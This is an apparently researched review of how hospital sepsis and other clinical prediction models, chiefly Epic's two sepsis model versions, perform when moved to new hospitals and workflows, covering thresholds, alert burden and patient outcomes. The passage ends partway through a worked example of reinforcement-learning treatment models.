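The best-known evaluation is Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The Michigan team found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported for its model.

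At a threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of those (12%) involved sepsis, and they made up 33% of all sepsis cases. The alarm could have helped just 183 of the septic patients (7%), who had both an alarm and a delay in getting antibiotics. Staff had already acted in good time for the other septic patients it caught.

Much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's arose because they disagreed about what the model should predict. Epic used billing codes and the time a clinician intervened, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria and discarded scores that came too late to be a warning. Kamran and colleagues' later test at the same hospital showed how much such late scores can raise the figure. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the 2021 study, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined the onset and timing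 of sepsis differently. The Michigan result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the model did worse because it was moved to a new hospital. It is better evidence that the model was poor at warning staff early, perhaps even at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

MedCity News (2021) reported Epic's objection that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model on patients. Because version 1's weights were fixed, such tuning would mostly have meant choosing a threshold and deciding who received the alarm. A different threshold would have changed the 33% and the 12%, but not the AUROC. Epic also pointed to a preprint from University of Colorado Health, which found the model more accurate than the early warning score in use there. That is a fair comparison for a hospital deciding whether to replace an old score, though a model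 can beat a weak score and still raise too many false alarms.

### Hospitals where version 1 did better or worse

To find out why the model's accuracy varied, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared its performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illnesses in sicker patients. For example, someone having chemotherapy may have a fever, a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count without being septic.

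Hospitals with the most sepsis have the most to gain from an early warning, but the model ranked their patients least accurately. Lyons and colleagues thought such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Because they studied only nine hospitals, they could not easily separate the effects of cancer, sepsis rates and other features of large referral centres.

Houston's county hospitals treat a different population, and version 1 did badly there too. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments during 2023, with the threshold set at 6, as Epic recommended. The alarm appeared in 4.9% of visits. Sepsis followed within six hours of 7.6% of alarms, and sensitivity by that measure was 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay those figures rose to 31% and 41%,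 but the higher figures count alarms that came after sepsis had begun as correct. Half of the septic patients with an alarm got it after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

The same threshold produced an alarm for 18% of patients in Michigan and 5% in Houston. Some of the difference comes from the populations, since the Michigan patients had all been admitted, while many emergency patients go home within hours. The software also lowered the Houston figure because it showed the alarm only when someone opened the patient's chart, so a high score that nobody looked at did not count as an alarm.

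A weak model can still help if staff respond well to it. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran a randomised quality-improvement project in its emergency department, where the alarm went to pharmacists as well as the treating clinicians. When staff could see the alarm, the patients it flagged got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A later study in a safety-net emergency department, which Dutta and colleagues cite, gave version 1 an AUROC of 0.77, so the alarm may have performed better at MetroHealth than at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues also describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% once the alarm was on. They trust this result less, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who are watching for sepsis tend to find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if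 no more patients survive.

Elsewhere the alarms wore people out. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory* reported in May 2026 that doctors ignored the alarms or hospitals turned them off.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic began work on a replacement in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. It also switched its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3, which did not exist when the company developed the first model, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, 2022). In a bigger change, Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own records before using it on patients, according to company documents obtained by STAT (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

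Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Epic developed it on records from three health systems. To tune it, a hospital keeps Epic's design and list of inputs, matches each input to its own records, and retrains the model on its past patients. Wong and colleagues write that the new version dealt with the earlier concerns about method, including the antibiotic inputs, but Dutta and colleagues still list medication records among its inputs.

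Wong and colleagues published the largest test in February 2026. They followed 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits, at four health systems from the day each system switched on version 2. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic referral centre, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals, and MetroHealth contributed one safety-net hospital, which treats many patients who can't pay. For comparison, the researchers found the threshold at each site that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

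| Health system | AUROC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of alarms that were correct | Sepsis cases excluded for want of a blood count in the first hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

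Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. Each site kept version 1 running in the background on the same patients, where its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and between 7% and 14% of its alarms were correct. When version 2 detected a case, the median warning before the patient met the sepsis criteria ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. The median warning before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

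The differences between sites follow the pattern Lyons and colleagues had found. The two referral centres had more sepsis and lower AUROCs. They also had fewer cases that began in the emergency department (39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon, against 60% at MetroHealth and 72% at Emory). Wong and colleagues think the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during a stay. Oregon still had the highest share of correct alarms, because sepsis was more common among its patients. Its nurses would therefore have had fewer false alarms per case than MetroHealth's, although a hospital choosing a model by AUROC alone would have expected more.

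Part of the spread probably comes from differences in which patients without sepsis each site saw. The median encounter lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth and about a day at the other two. A model can easily rank someone who comes in with a sprained wrist and leaves the same afternoon below a septic patient, so the same model will get a higher AUROC at a site with many such patients. Data from Dutta and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They ran a tuned copy of version 2 as a silent trial, with its scores hidden from staff, during 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in New England. The AUROC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted.

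The alarm's AUROC varied nearly as much across definitions of sepsis as it did across the four health systems. For the same patients and scores, Dutta and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.94 using the definition behind Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 using Sepsis-3, and 0.85 using the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

### The missing blood counts

The last column of the table shows local practice affecting the model directly. Epic had found in its own tests that first-hour scores were unreliable for patients without a complete blood count, a routine test that includes white cells and platelets. It advised hospitals to ignore those scores. This left no usable score for patients who became septic within the first hour and had no blood count, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude them.

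At Michigan that removed 30.1% of the septic patients. With a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 69.9%, the alarm could have caught only about 42% of all Michigan's cases in time. The same calculation gives 48% at MetroHealth, 51% in Oregon and 54% at Emory. How quickly a hospital draws blood and runs the test depends on its staffing, crowding and laboratory access, so two hospitals with equally sick patients and identical software could have quite different gaps in coverage.

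Many of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that they needed no alarm. Even so, a hospital manager who reads "60% sensitivity" will probably assume that it covers everyone. Drawing blood sooner might narrow the gap, but the hospital would then be changing its protocol to suit the model and taking on extra tests and laboratory work.

### Copying a threshold

If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of its own 14, its alarm would have gone off much less often and caught fewer than 60% of cases. The published figures don't show how many fewer, but if half of the septic patients who score above 14 never reach 37, the sensitivity would be 30%. Staff might welcome the change, because they would notice fewer false alarms and have no list of the patients the model had missed.

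If Emory had used Michigan's threshold of 14, it would have caught more than 60% of its sepsis cases but raised more false alarms. Mass General Brigham's figures illustrate this tradeoff. About 294 of every 10,000 encounters there involved sepsis. A threshold that caught 60% of those cases would have produced roughly 880 alarms, 176 of them correct. Lowering the threshold to 9, the value that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, would have caught 242 cases but produced about 2,120 alarms, or nearly 19 extra alarms for each extra case caught.

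Thresholds don't carry over partly because the scores are not probabilities, so a score of 30 out of 100 does not mean a 30% risk. Every site had also retrained the model on its own records, so a 30 at Emory and a 30 at Michigan came from models with different parameters. Epic suggests 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2, but to catch 60% of cases, Michigan would need a lower threshold and the other three sites could use a higher one.

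One threshold may not suit even a single health system. At Mass General Brigham, the best-balanced threshold was 9 across all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department. Even at 18, more than a third of those admitted patients would have set off the alarm. A hospital can find such thresholds only by comparing its own patients' scores with their outcomes, so it has to collect scores for a while before it can sensibly choose a threshold.

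### Counting patients or counting predictions

The AUROCs so far in this section count each hospital stay once. The usual method takes the highest score each patient reached before sepsis began, or before going home, and compares the peaks of septic patients with those of the rest. But version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and staff have to react to each alarm without knowing how the stay will end.

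Suppose a patient develops sepsis on the third day. On the first day, the score passes the threshold for two hours, then falls back. It passes the threshold again six hours before sepsis begins and stays there. Counting by hospitalisation gives one success. If each score is instead counted as a prediction of whether sepsis will begin within eight hours, the same stay gives 24 correct warnings, eight false warnings on the first day, and eight wrongly low scores at the start of the final eight hours before sepsis.

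Tuttle, Maas and colleagues did both calculations in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), using 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston, where version 2 was running silently. Per hospitalisation, the AUROC was 0.86, and at a threshold of 25 there were six false alarms for each correct one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alarms for each correct one.

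The researchers argue that the first method overstates the model's accuracy. For septic patients, they had used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, a window that nobody could have identified at the time, and ignored any false alarms from earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they used the highest score from the whole stay. Half of those patients had left within 4.7 hours, so even counting the whole stay gave the model little time to make a mistake.

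Other teams found a smaller drop:

| Test of version 2 | Copy of the model | AUROC per hospitalisation or visit | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | Tuned at each site | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (sepsis within 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues, Mass General Brigham | Tuned | 0.89 | 0.84 (within 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues, Tufts | Untuned | 0.86 | 0.62 (within 8 hours) |

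The difference between 0.84 and 0.62 may not be due to tuning alone, because the AUROCs were calculated differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated one for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital for the same length of time. The other two teams appear to have pooled scores from all hours. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, and high scores were also much more common in the first two hours than later. Pooling therefore raises the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, even though nurses already know that these patients are at higher risk. The hour-by-hour method removes that advantage. It is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

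Even the better per-prediction results would mean a lot of work for staff. At the thresholds in the four-system study, they would have had to check between 21 and 35 alarms to find one patient who became septic in the next 12 hours, or between four and eight to find one who became septic at any point in the stay. Wong and colleagues suggest that the longer time window suits a decision made once per patient, such as adding someone to a watchlist. An alarm that interrupts a nurse for immediate action should be judged on the 12-hour measure.

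Hospitals commonly cope by muting repeat alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend this because they found that muting for eight hours after each alarm greatly reduced the number of alarms, though most of the remaining ones were still false. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alarms for eight hours in their own data, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They think that patients who go on to develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early, and that muting then blocks a later alarm that would have been correct. A hospital that mutes its alarms therefore needs to test the muted version, since that is the one its staff will see.

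### What remains uncertain about version 2

Every site in the four-system study had tuned its copy of version 2, so Wong and colleagues state that they cannot comment on how it performs untuned. A hospital that installs it as supplied cannot assume it will get the study's results.

The Tufts researchers did test the untuned model, and it performed well when measured per hospitalisation. Its AUROC of 0.86 is within the range of the four tuned sites, and its 62% sensitivity, with 14.5% of alarms correct, is close to Michigan's result. However, this was a single regional network, and the researchers defined sepsis with quick SOFA, a simpler organ score based on three bedside signs. They report that Epic had trained the model on the same definition, which may have helped its performance. Measuring what tuning adds would require running the tuned and untuned models on the same patients, which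 neither study did. Tuttle and colleagues expect that tuning would have improved the results at Tufts.

The four-system study also had its alarms switched on. An alarm can prompt the orders that a Sepsis-3 label depends on, so the model could have helped to create some of the cases it was credited with predicting. A large effect is less likely because Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, and each site had already been using version 1 alarms. The similar AUROC in Mass General Brigham's silent trial is also reassuring. In that trial, however, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first lactate order. This was a much larger fall than at the four systems, although the restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison. Neither study measured whether version 2 saves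 lives.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), from researchers at Northwell Health in New York, pools 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. The sepsis model's pooled AUROC was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. Epic's index of general deterioration had the highest, at 0.79, and its model for predicting missed appointments had the lowest, at 0.62. Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models. It said the current sepsis model has built-in tuning and had passed an independent test at four health systems.

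The reply is fair about version 2. The review's search ended in August 2025, six months before the four-system study came out, and 0.65 would be a poor guide to how well a tuned copy works in a hospital today. But version 1 was still in use. Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were using version 2. It told Wong and colleagues that by August 2025 version 2 had reached 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, while more than 100 organisations were still on version 1. Epic did not say how many hospitals the organisations on version 1 had.

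## Have other hospital alarms kept working in new hospitals and workflows?

The best evidence that a sepsis model can transfer to other hospitals comes from Sepsis Watch, an alarm that Duke University in North Carolina has run since November 2018. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested it on past records from Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio, covering 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in 2020 and 2021. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site.

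### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Sepsis Watch is a recurrent neural network, a model that processes a record as a sequence and updates its estimate as new values arrive. Duke trained it on visits from 2014 and 2015. In the Ohio test, it produced a score every hour for up to 36 hours and sent no new alerts for eight hours after each alert. An alert counted as correct only if the patient met the sepsis criteria within the next 12 hours.

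A preprint of the study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives results for each department at several alarm thresholds. The last three columns below use a threshold of 0.6.

| Emergency department | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve | Alerts per day | Share of alerts that were correct | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 3.8% | 0.919 | 0.252 | 29 | 20% | 84% |
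| Barberton Hospital | 3.7% | 0.906 | 0.248 | 12 | 19% | 82% |
| Green (no hospital attached) | 1.0% | 0.960 | 0.177 | 3 | 13% | 91% |
| Wadsworth (no hospital attached) | 1.9% | 0.928 | 0.216 | 3 | 18% | 86% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, also called positive predictive value, and recall is sensitivity. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision across all levels of sensitivity. A model that guessed would score about the same as the sepsis rate, so 0.177 to 0.252 is far better than chance, but most alerts are still false. Green had the best AUROC of the four departments but the lowest share of correct alerts, because so few of its patients had sepsis.

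At Akron City, staff would have received about 29 alerts a day, of which five or six would have been correct. The correct ones came an average of 4.2 hours before the patient met the criteria. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would have reduced the alerts to 14 a day but lowered sensitivity from 84% to 55%. The department saw about six septic patients a day, so nearly two more a day would have had no alert.

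Several features of the test probably helped the model. The setting was similar, since Duke also used the model in an emergency department. Many visits were short (a median of 2.4 hours at Wadsworth), which tends to raise the AUROC, as in the tests of Epic's model. The sepsis label required two signs of inflammation, one sign of organ damage and an order for a blood culture. Most of these criteria are based on measurements, so the label depends less on local habits than a billing code does. Valan and colleagues also credit the diversity of the training data. About 30% of the Duke patients were Black, and at Summa the model ranked risk about equally well among Black and White patients.

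The culture order is the weak point because Sepsis Watch's inputs include laboratory results and the drugs patients have received, so its scores may partly reflect the suspicions of clinicians who are about to order a culture. The team did not report a test using only scores from before the first culture order. Epic's first model did no better than guessing on that test. It is also hard to tell how much accuracy Sepsis Watch lost in the move, because the preprint gives Duke AUROCs of 0.83, 0.882 and 0.943 in different places. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.257 at Duke and 0.24 across Summa, which suggests a small loss at most. The researchers, who included the model's developers and staff of the company Cohere Med, worked entirely from past records, so nobody at Summa had to respond to an alert.

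### A Boston score in Utrecht

*Transportability and Implementation Challenges of Early Warning Scores for Septic Shock* (Niemantsverdriet, Varkila and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to install a different alarm, TREWScore, at University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. The team gave up before it could measure the alarm's accuracy there. TREWScore, published in 2015, warns of septic shock. Its developers trained it on intensive-care records from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC database, where it had an AUROC of 0.83 and gave a median of 28.2 hours' warning.

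The first problem was that the two hospitals' patient records differed greatly. Sepsis was recorded in 31.9% of stays in Boston and 14.2% in Utrecht. Some of that gap may come from the labels, since Boston's figure relied on billing codes, while doctors in Utrecht assessed each intensive-care patient for sepsis daily for a national registry. Among patients who went into shock, the median time from admission to shock was also shorter in Boston, at 19.6 hours compared with 44.4 in Utrecht. Dutch hospitals have fewer intensive-care beds and keep them for more acutely ill patients.

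The team then tried to match TREWScore's 54 candidate inputs to Utrecht's records. It found 31 ready to use and converted the units of seven more. It had to calculate another 14 from other data and extract one from free text. The team could not reproduce the last input, the time since an organ first began to fail, because the original paper had not defined it clearly.

Some inputs that looked ready would still have caused problems in live use. TREWScore took chronic illnesses from billing codes, which Utrecht's intensive-care data did not include. The registry had equivalents, but doctors had up to 24 hours after admission to enter them, so a live alarm might not have had them during the first day. The team also could not find out which form of bilirubin the Boston laboratory had measured, or on what machine.

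Niemantsverdriet and colleagues decided that the likely benefit did not justify the work, which would have included changing how their clinicians recorded data. Their experience shows how much work a move can take, but not how well TREWScore would have predicted shock in Utrecht. Duke and Summa are both American and use similar codes and units, which probably spared the Sepsis Watch team much of this work.

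### Hidden hospitals and other countries

In 2019 PhysioNet, the research archive that distributes MIMIC, ran a public contest to predict sepsis in intensive care. Entrants trained their models on records from two American hospital systems. The organisers scored the models on unseen patients from both systems and on patients from a third, whose records they kept hidden. According to Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the scoring rewarded early warnings and penalised late, false and much-too-early ones.

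*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) reports the results on a scale where perfect predictions score 1 and a program that never raises an alarm scores 0. The winning entry scored about 0.43 at each of the two familiar hospital systems but below zero, worse than having no alarm, at the hidden one. The score depends on the alarm threshold as well as on how well a model ranks patients, so part of the fall may be due to a threshold that suited only the first two systems.

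Moor, Bennett and colleagues (2023) tested transfer between countries in *Predicting sepsis using deep learning across international sites*, using 136,478 intensive-care admissions from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Singla, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, give the AUROC as 0.846 on patients from the training databases and 0.761 on databases not used in training. Local tuning raised the lower figure to 0.807, recovering a little over half of the loss.

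A more recent test in Berlin found a larger drop in performance. Do and colleagues trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV and ran it unchanged on 40,132 admissions to eight intensive care units at the Charité hospital. The AUROC was 0.84 on Boston patients and 0.67 in Berlin. The model's inputs included whether each measurement was missing, which the researchers acknowledge can reflect a hospital's testing habits. The label also changed because the Berlin data had no culture results, so the team counted an infection as suspected when a patient received antibiotics for at least three days.

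The tasks differ, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the one from Ohio. Intensive care stays are longer and harder to rank than emergency department visits, and the patients' records contain far more treatment for a model to learn from. None of these teams ran Sepsis Watch in an intensive care unit, or their own models in an emergency department, so nobody knows how much of the difference comes from the setting and how much from the models.

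### Did patients live longer?

An alarm can be accurate in a new hospital and still make no difference to patients, for example if staff ignore it or would have acted just as soon without it. The best-known study of outcomes is about the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from the Johns Hopkins group that had earlier developed TREWScore. When TREWS raises an alert, a clinician is supposed to open it and confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis.

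Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026), in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, summarise the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (a relative reduction of 18.7%) when a clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. These figures imply adjusted death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation in that time and 18% without it.

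The study compared prompt and slow responses to an alert, so it provides little evidence about what would have happened with no alarm. It also did not randomize how quickly clinicians responded. A nurse or doctor who confirms an alert within three hours may be working on a quieter shift, where every other part of care is faster too. The patient may also have a more typical case of sepsis, which is easier to confirm and treat. Statistical adjustment can remove such differences only where they appear in the record.

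COMPOSER, a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego that does not score patients unlike those in its training data, had an AUROC above 0.92 in tests across two American health systems, according to Singla and colleagues. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 6,217 septic patients from before and after two San Diego emergency departments began sending its alerts to nurses. Deaths in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, a relative reduction of 17%, and more patients received the full set of recommended early treatments. Other improvements in care could explain these changes, although the team modelled earlier trends to allow for this. Because COMPOSER was developed in San Diego, the study does not show that another hospital would see the same benefit.

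Randomised trials offer stronger evidence about benefit, and two large ones appeared in 2025. In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested an alarm called CONCERN on 74 hospital units in two American health systems, with 60,893 hospital stays. CONCERN detects signs of worry in nurses' record-keeping, such as extra vital signs taken at night or comments added to a reading. Patients on units that used it had a 35.6% lower risk of death at any given time than those on other units. They also went home sooner and had more unplanned transfers to intensive care, which suggests that staff acted on the warnings.

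CONCERN relies almost entirely on local practice, and it apparently saved lives, but its developers designed it with data from the same two health systems where it was tested. It would receive different signals from a hospital with different charting rules, where nurses take extra readings because a protocol requires them.

The other trial tested a much simpler alarm based on quick SOFA, which counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues studied 60,055 patients on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The wards switched on the alarm in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison. With the alarm on, deaths in hospital within 90 days were 15% lower in relative terms.

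Researchers had derived quick SOFA mainly from the Pittsburgh records used to develop Sepsis-3, so a rule based on American patients helped in hospitals on another continent. This may be because it uses no test orders, drugs or billing codes. The trial did not compare it with a machine-learning model, so a more accurate alarm might have saved more patients, or fewer if staff had trusted it less.

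### Who gets the alert

TREWS's result seems to have depended partly on how clinicians used it. In the AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, a doctor says clinicians were much more likely to respond to TREWS alerts than clinicians in earlier studies of such alarms. If a hospital adopts an alarm without the routine around it, its clinicians may respond differently even if the scores are the same.

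Hospitals have arranged that routine in several ways:

| Alarm | Who sees the alert first | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch at Duke | A rapid response nurse | Telephones the emergency doctor |
| TREWS | The treating clinicians | Confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis |
| A vendor's sepsis model for children | The bedside nurse | Clinicians call a "sepsis huddle" |
| Epic's deterioration index, in one 2026 study | The rapid response team | Goes to the patient |

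Duke's arrangement depended on its nurses' skills as well as the software. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes how the nurses learned when to phone a busy doctor and how to raise the possibility of sepsis without seeming to overrule the doctor. A hospital where nurses rarely challenge doctors would have to build that kind of working relationship before the same phone calls could work.

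The children's model tested in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) interrupts the nurse with an on-screen alert. The alert is hard to miss, but a false alarm immediately takes up the nurse's time and can take other clinicians away from their patients for the huddle.

Sending the alert straight to a rapid response team removes the step in which a ward nurse decides whether to call for help. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study in which Nahass and colleagues sent alerts from Epic's deterioration index this way. The team was called out more often and fewer inpatients died, though the study shows only an association. The index is only moderately accurate, so sending alerts directly to the team may have mattered as much as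 the score.

Staffing limits which arrangement a hospital can copy. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during Duke's six-month pilot, Sepsis Watch found about 14 patients a day who already met the sepsis criteria and seven more at high risk. Akron City's load would be heavier, at 29 alerts a day. If each took 15 minutes to check, one nurse would need more than seven hours, nearly a full shift. Wadsworth's three alerts would take 45 minutes, too little to justify a dedicated nurse, and a department with no hospital attached may have no rapid response team to send them to. Its alerts would probably go to whichever nurse was on duty, who would also have patients to look after. If that nurse reached an alert three hours late, most of the average 3.7-hour warning would be gone.

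Unclear instructions can keep a model from being useful even in the hospital it was meant for. Singapore General Hospital has used CARES-ML, which predicts death and long intensive-care stays after surgery, since 2023. *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)* (Linh Thai, 2026) reports interviews with 27 nurses and doctors who had used it. They thought it could help with ambiguous cases, but many did not know what they were supposed to do about a high score or whose job it was to act. Professional hierarchy made this worse, and using the score became a formality. The interviews cannot establish whether patients were harmed or helped, but they show how a validated model can have little effect on care.

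### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's tool for grading photographs of the retina is an older example of an accurate model failing because of the workflow around it. The tool checks for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. In Thailand, nurses at local clinics took the photographs and sent them to eye specialists, and patients could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The tool was meant to give them one within minutes.

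In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed 11 clinics using a tool that grades photographs of the retina. A good photograph requires a dark room so that the pupil widens, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The tool rejected any image that was too poor to grade safely. In the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, including some in which nurses could see a healthy retina.

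Rejecting a poor image is a sensible precaution, but the study's protocol then required the patient to see a specialist at another hospital. For many patients this meant a day off work and a long journey, perhaps unnecessarily. Some nurses began to discourage patients from taking part. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because each image had to be uploaded. When one clinic lost its connection for two hours, it screened about 100 patients that day instead of the usual 200.

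The team responded by changing the routine as well as the software. Specialists began to review doubtful images alongside the patient's record, so a rejected image no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022) later tested the tool in nine Thai primary-care clinics. Among 7,651 patients, it detected 91% of those with sight-threatening disease, compared with 85% for the specialists who reviewed the images, and both had a specificity of about 95%. Accuracy measured on good images could not have predicted the early problems, which came from rooms, connections and referral rules.

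### Delirium and body temperature

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that the setting still matters for newer models. The first concerns delirium, a sudden confusion that is common among older hospital patients and easy to miss. Mount Sinai Hospital in New York developed a model that combines notes with other data from the patient's record. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*, when the model flags a patient, a specially trained team assesses them and plans treatment if needed.

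The researchers then switched the model on at Mount Sinai Morningside, a separate hospital in the same system, without retraining it. They published the results in *JAMA Network Open*, and Yesil (2026), in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, gives the main figures:

| | Original hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 19.4% | 25.9% |

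This was a live test, so in one respect it is stronger evidence than the Summa study of past records. At Morningside the monthly share of patients with detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. At the original hospital it rose about fourfold. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification* also reports that daily doses of sedatives and antipsychotic drugs at the original hospital were lower after the model went live. Stays there became longer, which the researchers attribute to sicker patients. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications at Morningside.

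The AUROC may overstate how well the model ranks patients, because staff can record delirium only when somebody looks for it. If the trained team mostly visits patients the model has flagged, it will find more delirium among them and miss some among the rest. Two hospitals in one system also tend to share software, note templates and training. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* reports that a different delirium model, for older patients in intensive care, had an AUROC of about 0.85 on its own data and 0.74 to 0.78 on an outside database.

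The second study, a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, covers models that predict which surgical patients will become too cold. A body temperature below 36°C during an operation raises the risk of bleeding and infection. The review pooled 28 studies with 60,796 patients. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports a concordance index of 0.84 in internal tests and 0.76 in external ones. For a yes-or-no outcome, this index is the same as the AUROC. Specificity in the external tests was as low as 58%.

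A score of 0.76 is still much better than guessing, so "fail" is too strong a word. The two averages may also come from partly different sets of models, since many developers never test theirs elsewhere, so the gap does not measure how much any one model lost. But the models do depend on how a hospital runs its operating theatres, because their inputs include room temperature and the length of the operation. A hospital that keeps its theatres warmer, or warms every patient beforehand, can change both the inputs and the risk. Many of the models also used information that only becomes available during or after the operation, such as its total length, so staff would not have it when deciding whether to warm a patient beforehand.

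## How does a program learn treatments from clinicians' records?

The models described so far predict what will happen to a patient and leave staff to decide how to respond. A treatment model suggests the drug or dose, which is harder to learn from records. The record contains the outcome an alarm has to predict but not what would have happened under a different treatment, as the review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* points out. If a patient received two litres of fluid and survived, nobody knows how the same patient would have done with one litre and a vasopressor.

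### One patient in three steps

Researchers usually divide a patient's stay into equal blocks of time, often four hours long. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the traditional treatment for septic shock is to aim for a mean blood pressure above 65 mmHg, give at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram (2,100 mL for a 70 kg patient), and start a vasopressor if the shock persists.

| Hours | State | Action | Reward |
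|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Mean pressure 58, lactate 4.0 | 1,500 mL of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 |
| 4–8 | Mean pressure 61, lactate 3.4 | 600 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0 |
| 8–12 | Mean pressure 68, lactate 2.1 | 100 mL of fluid, norepinephrine at 0.06 | +100, because the patient is alive 90 days later |

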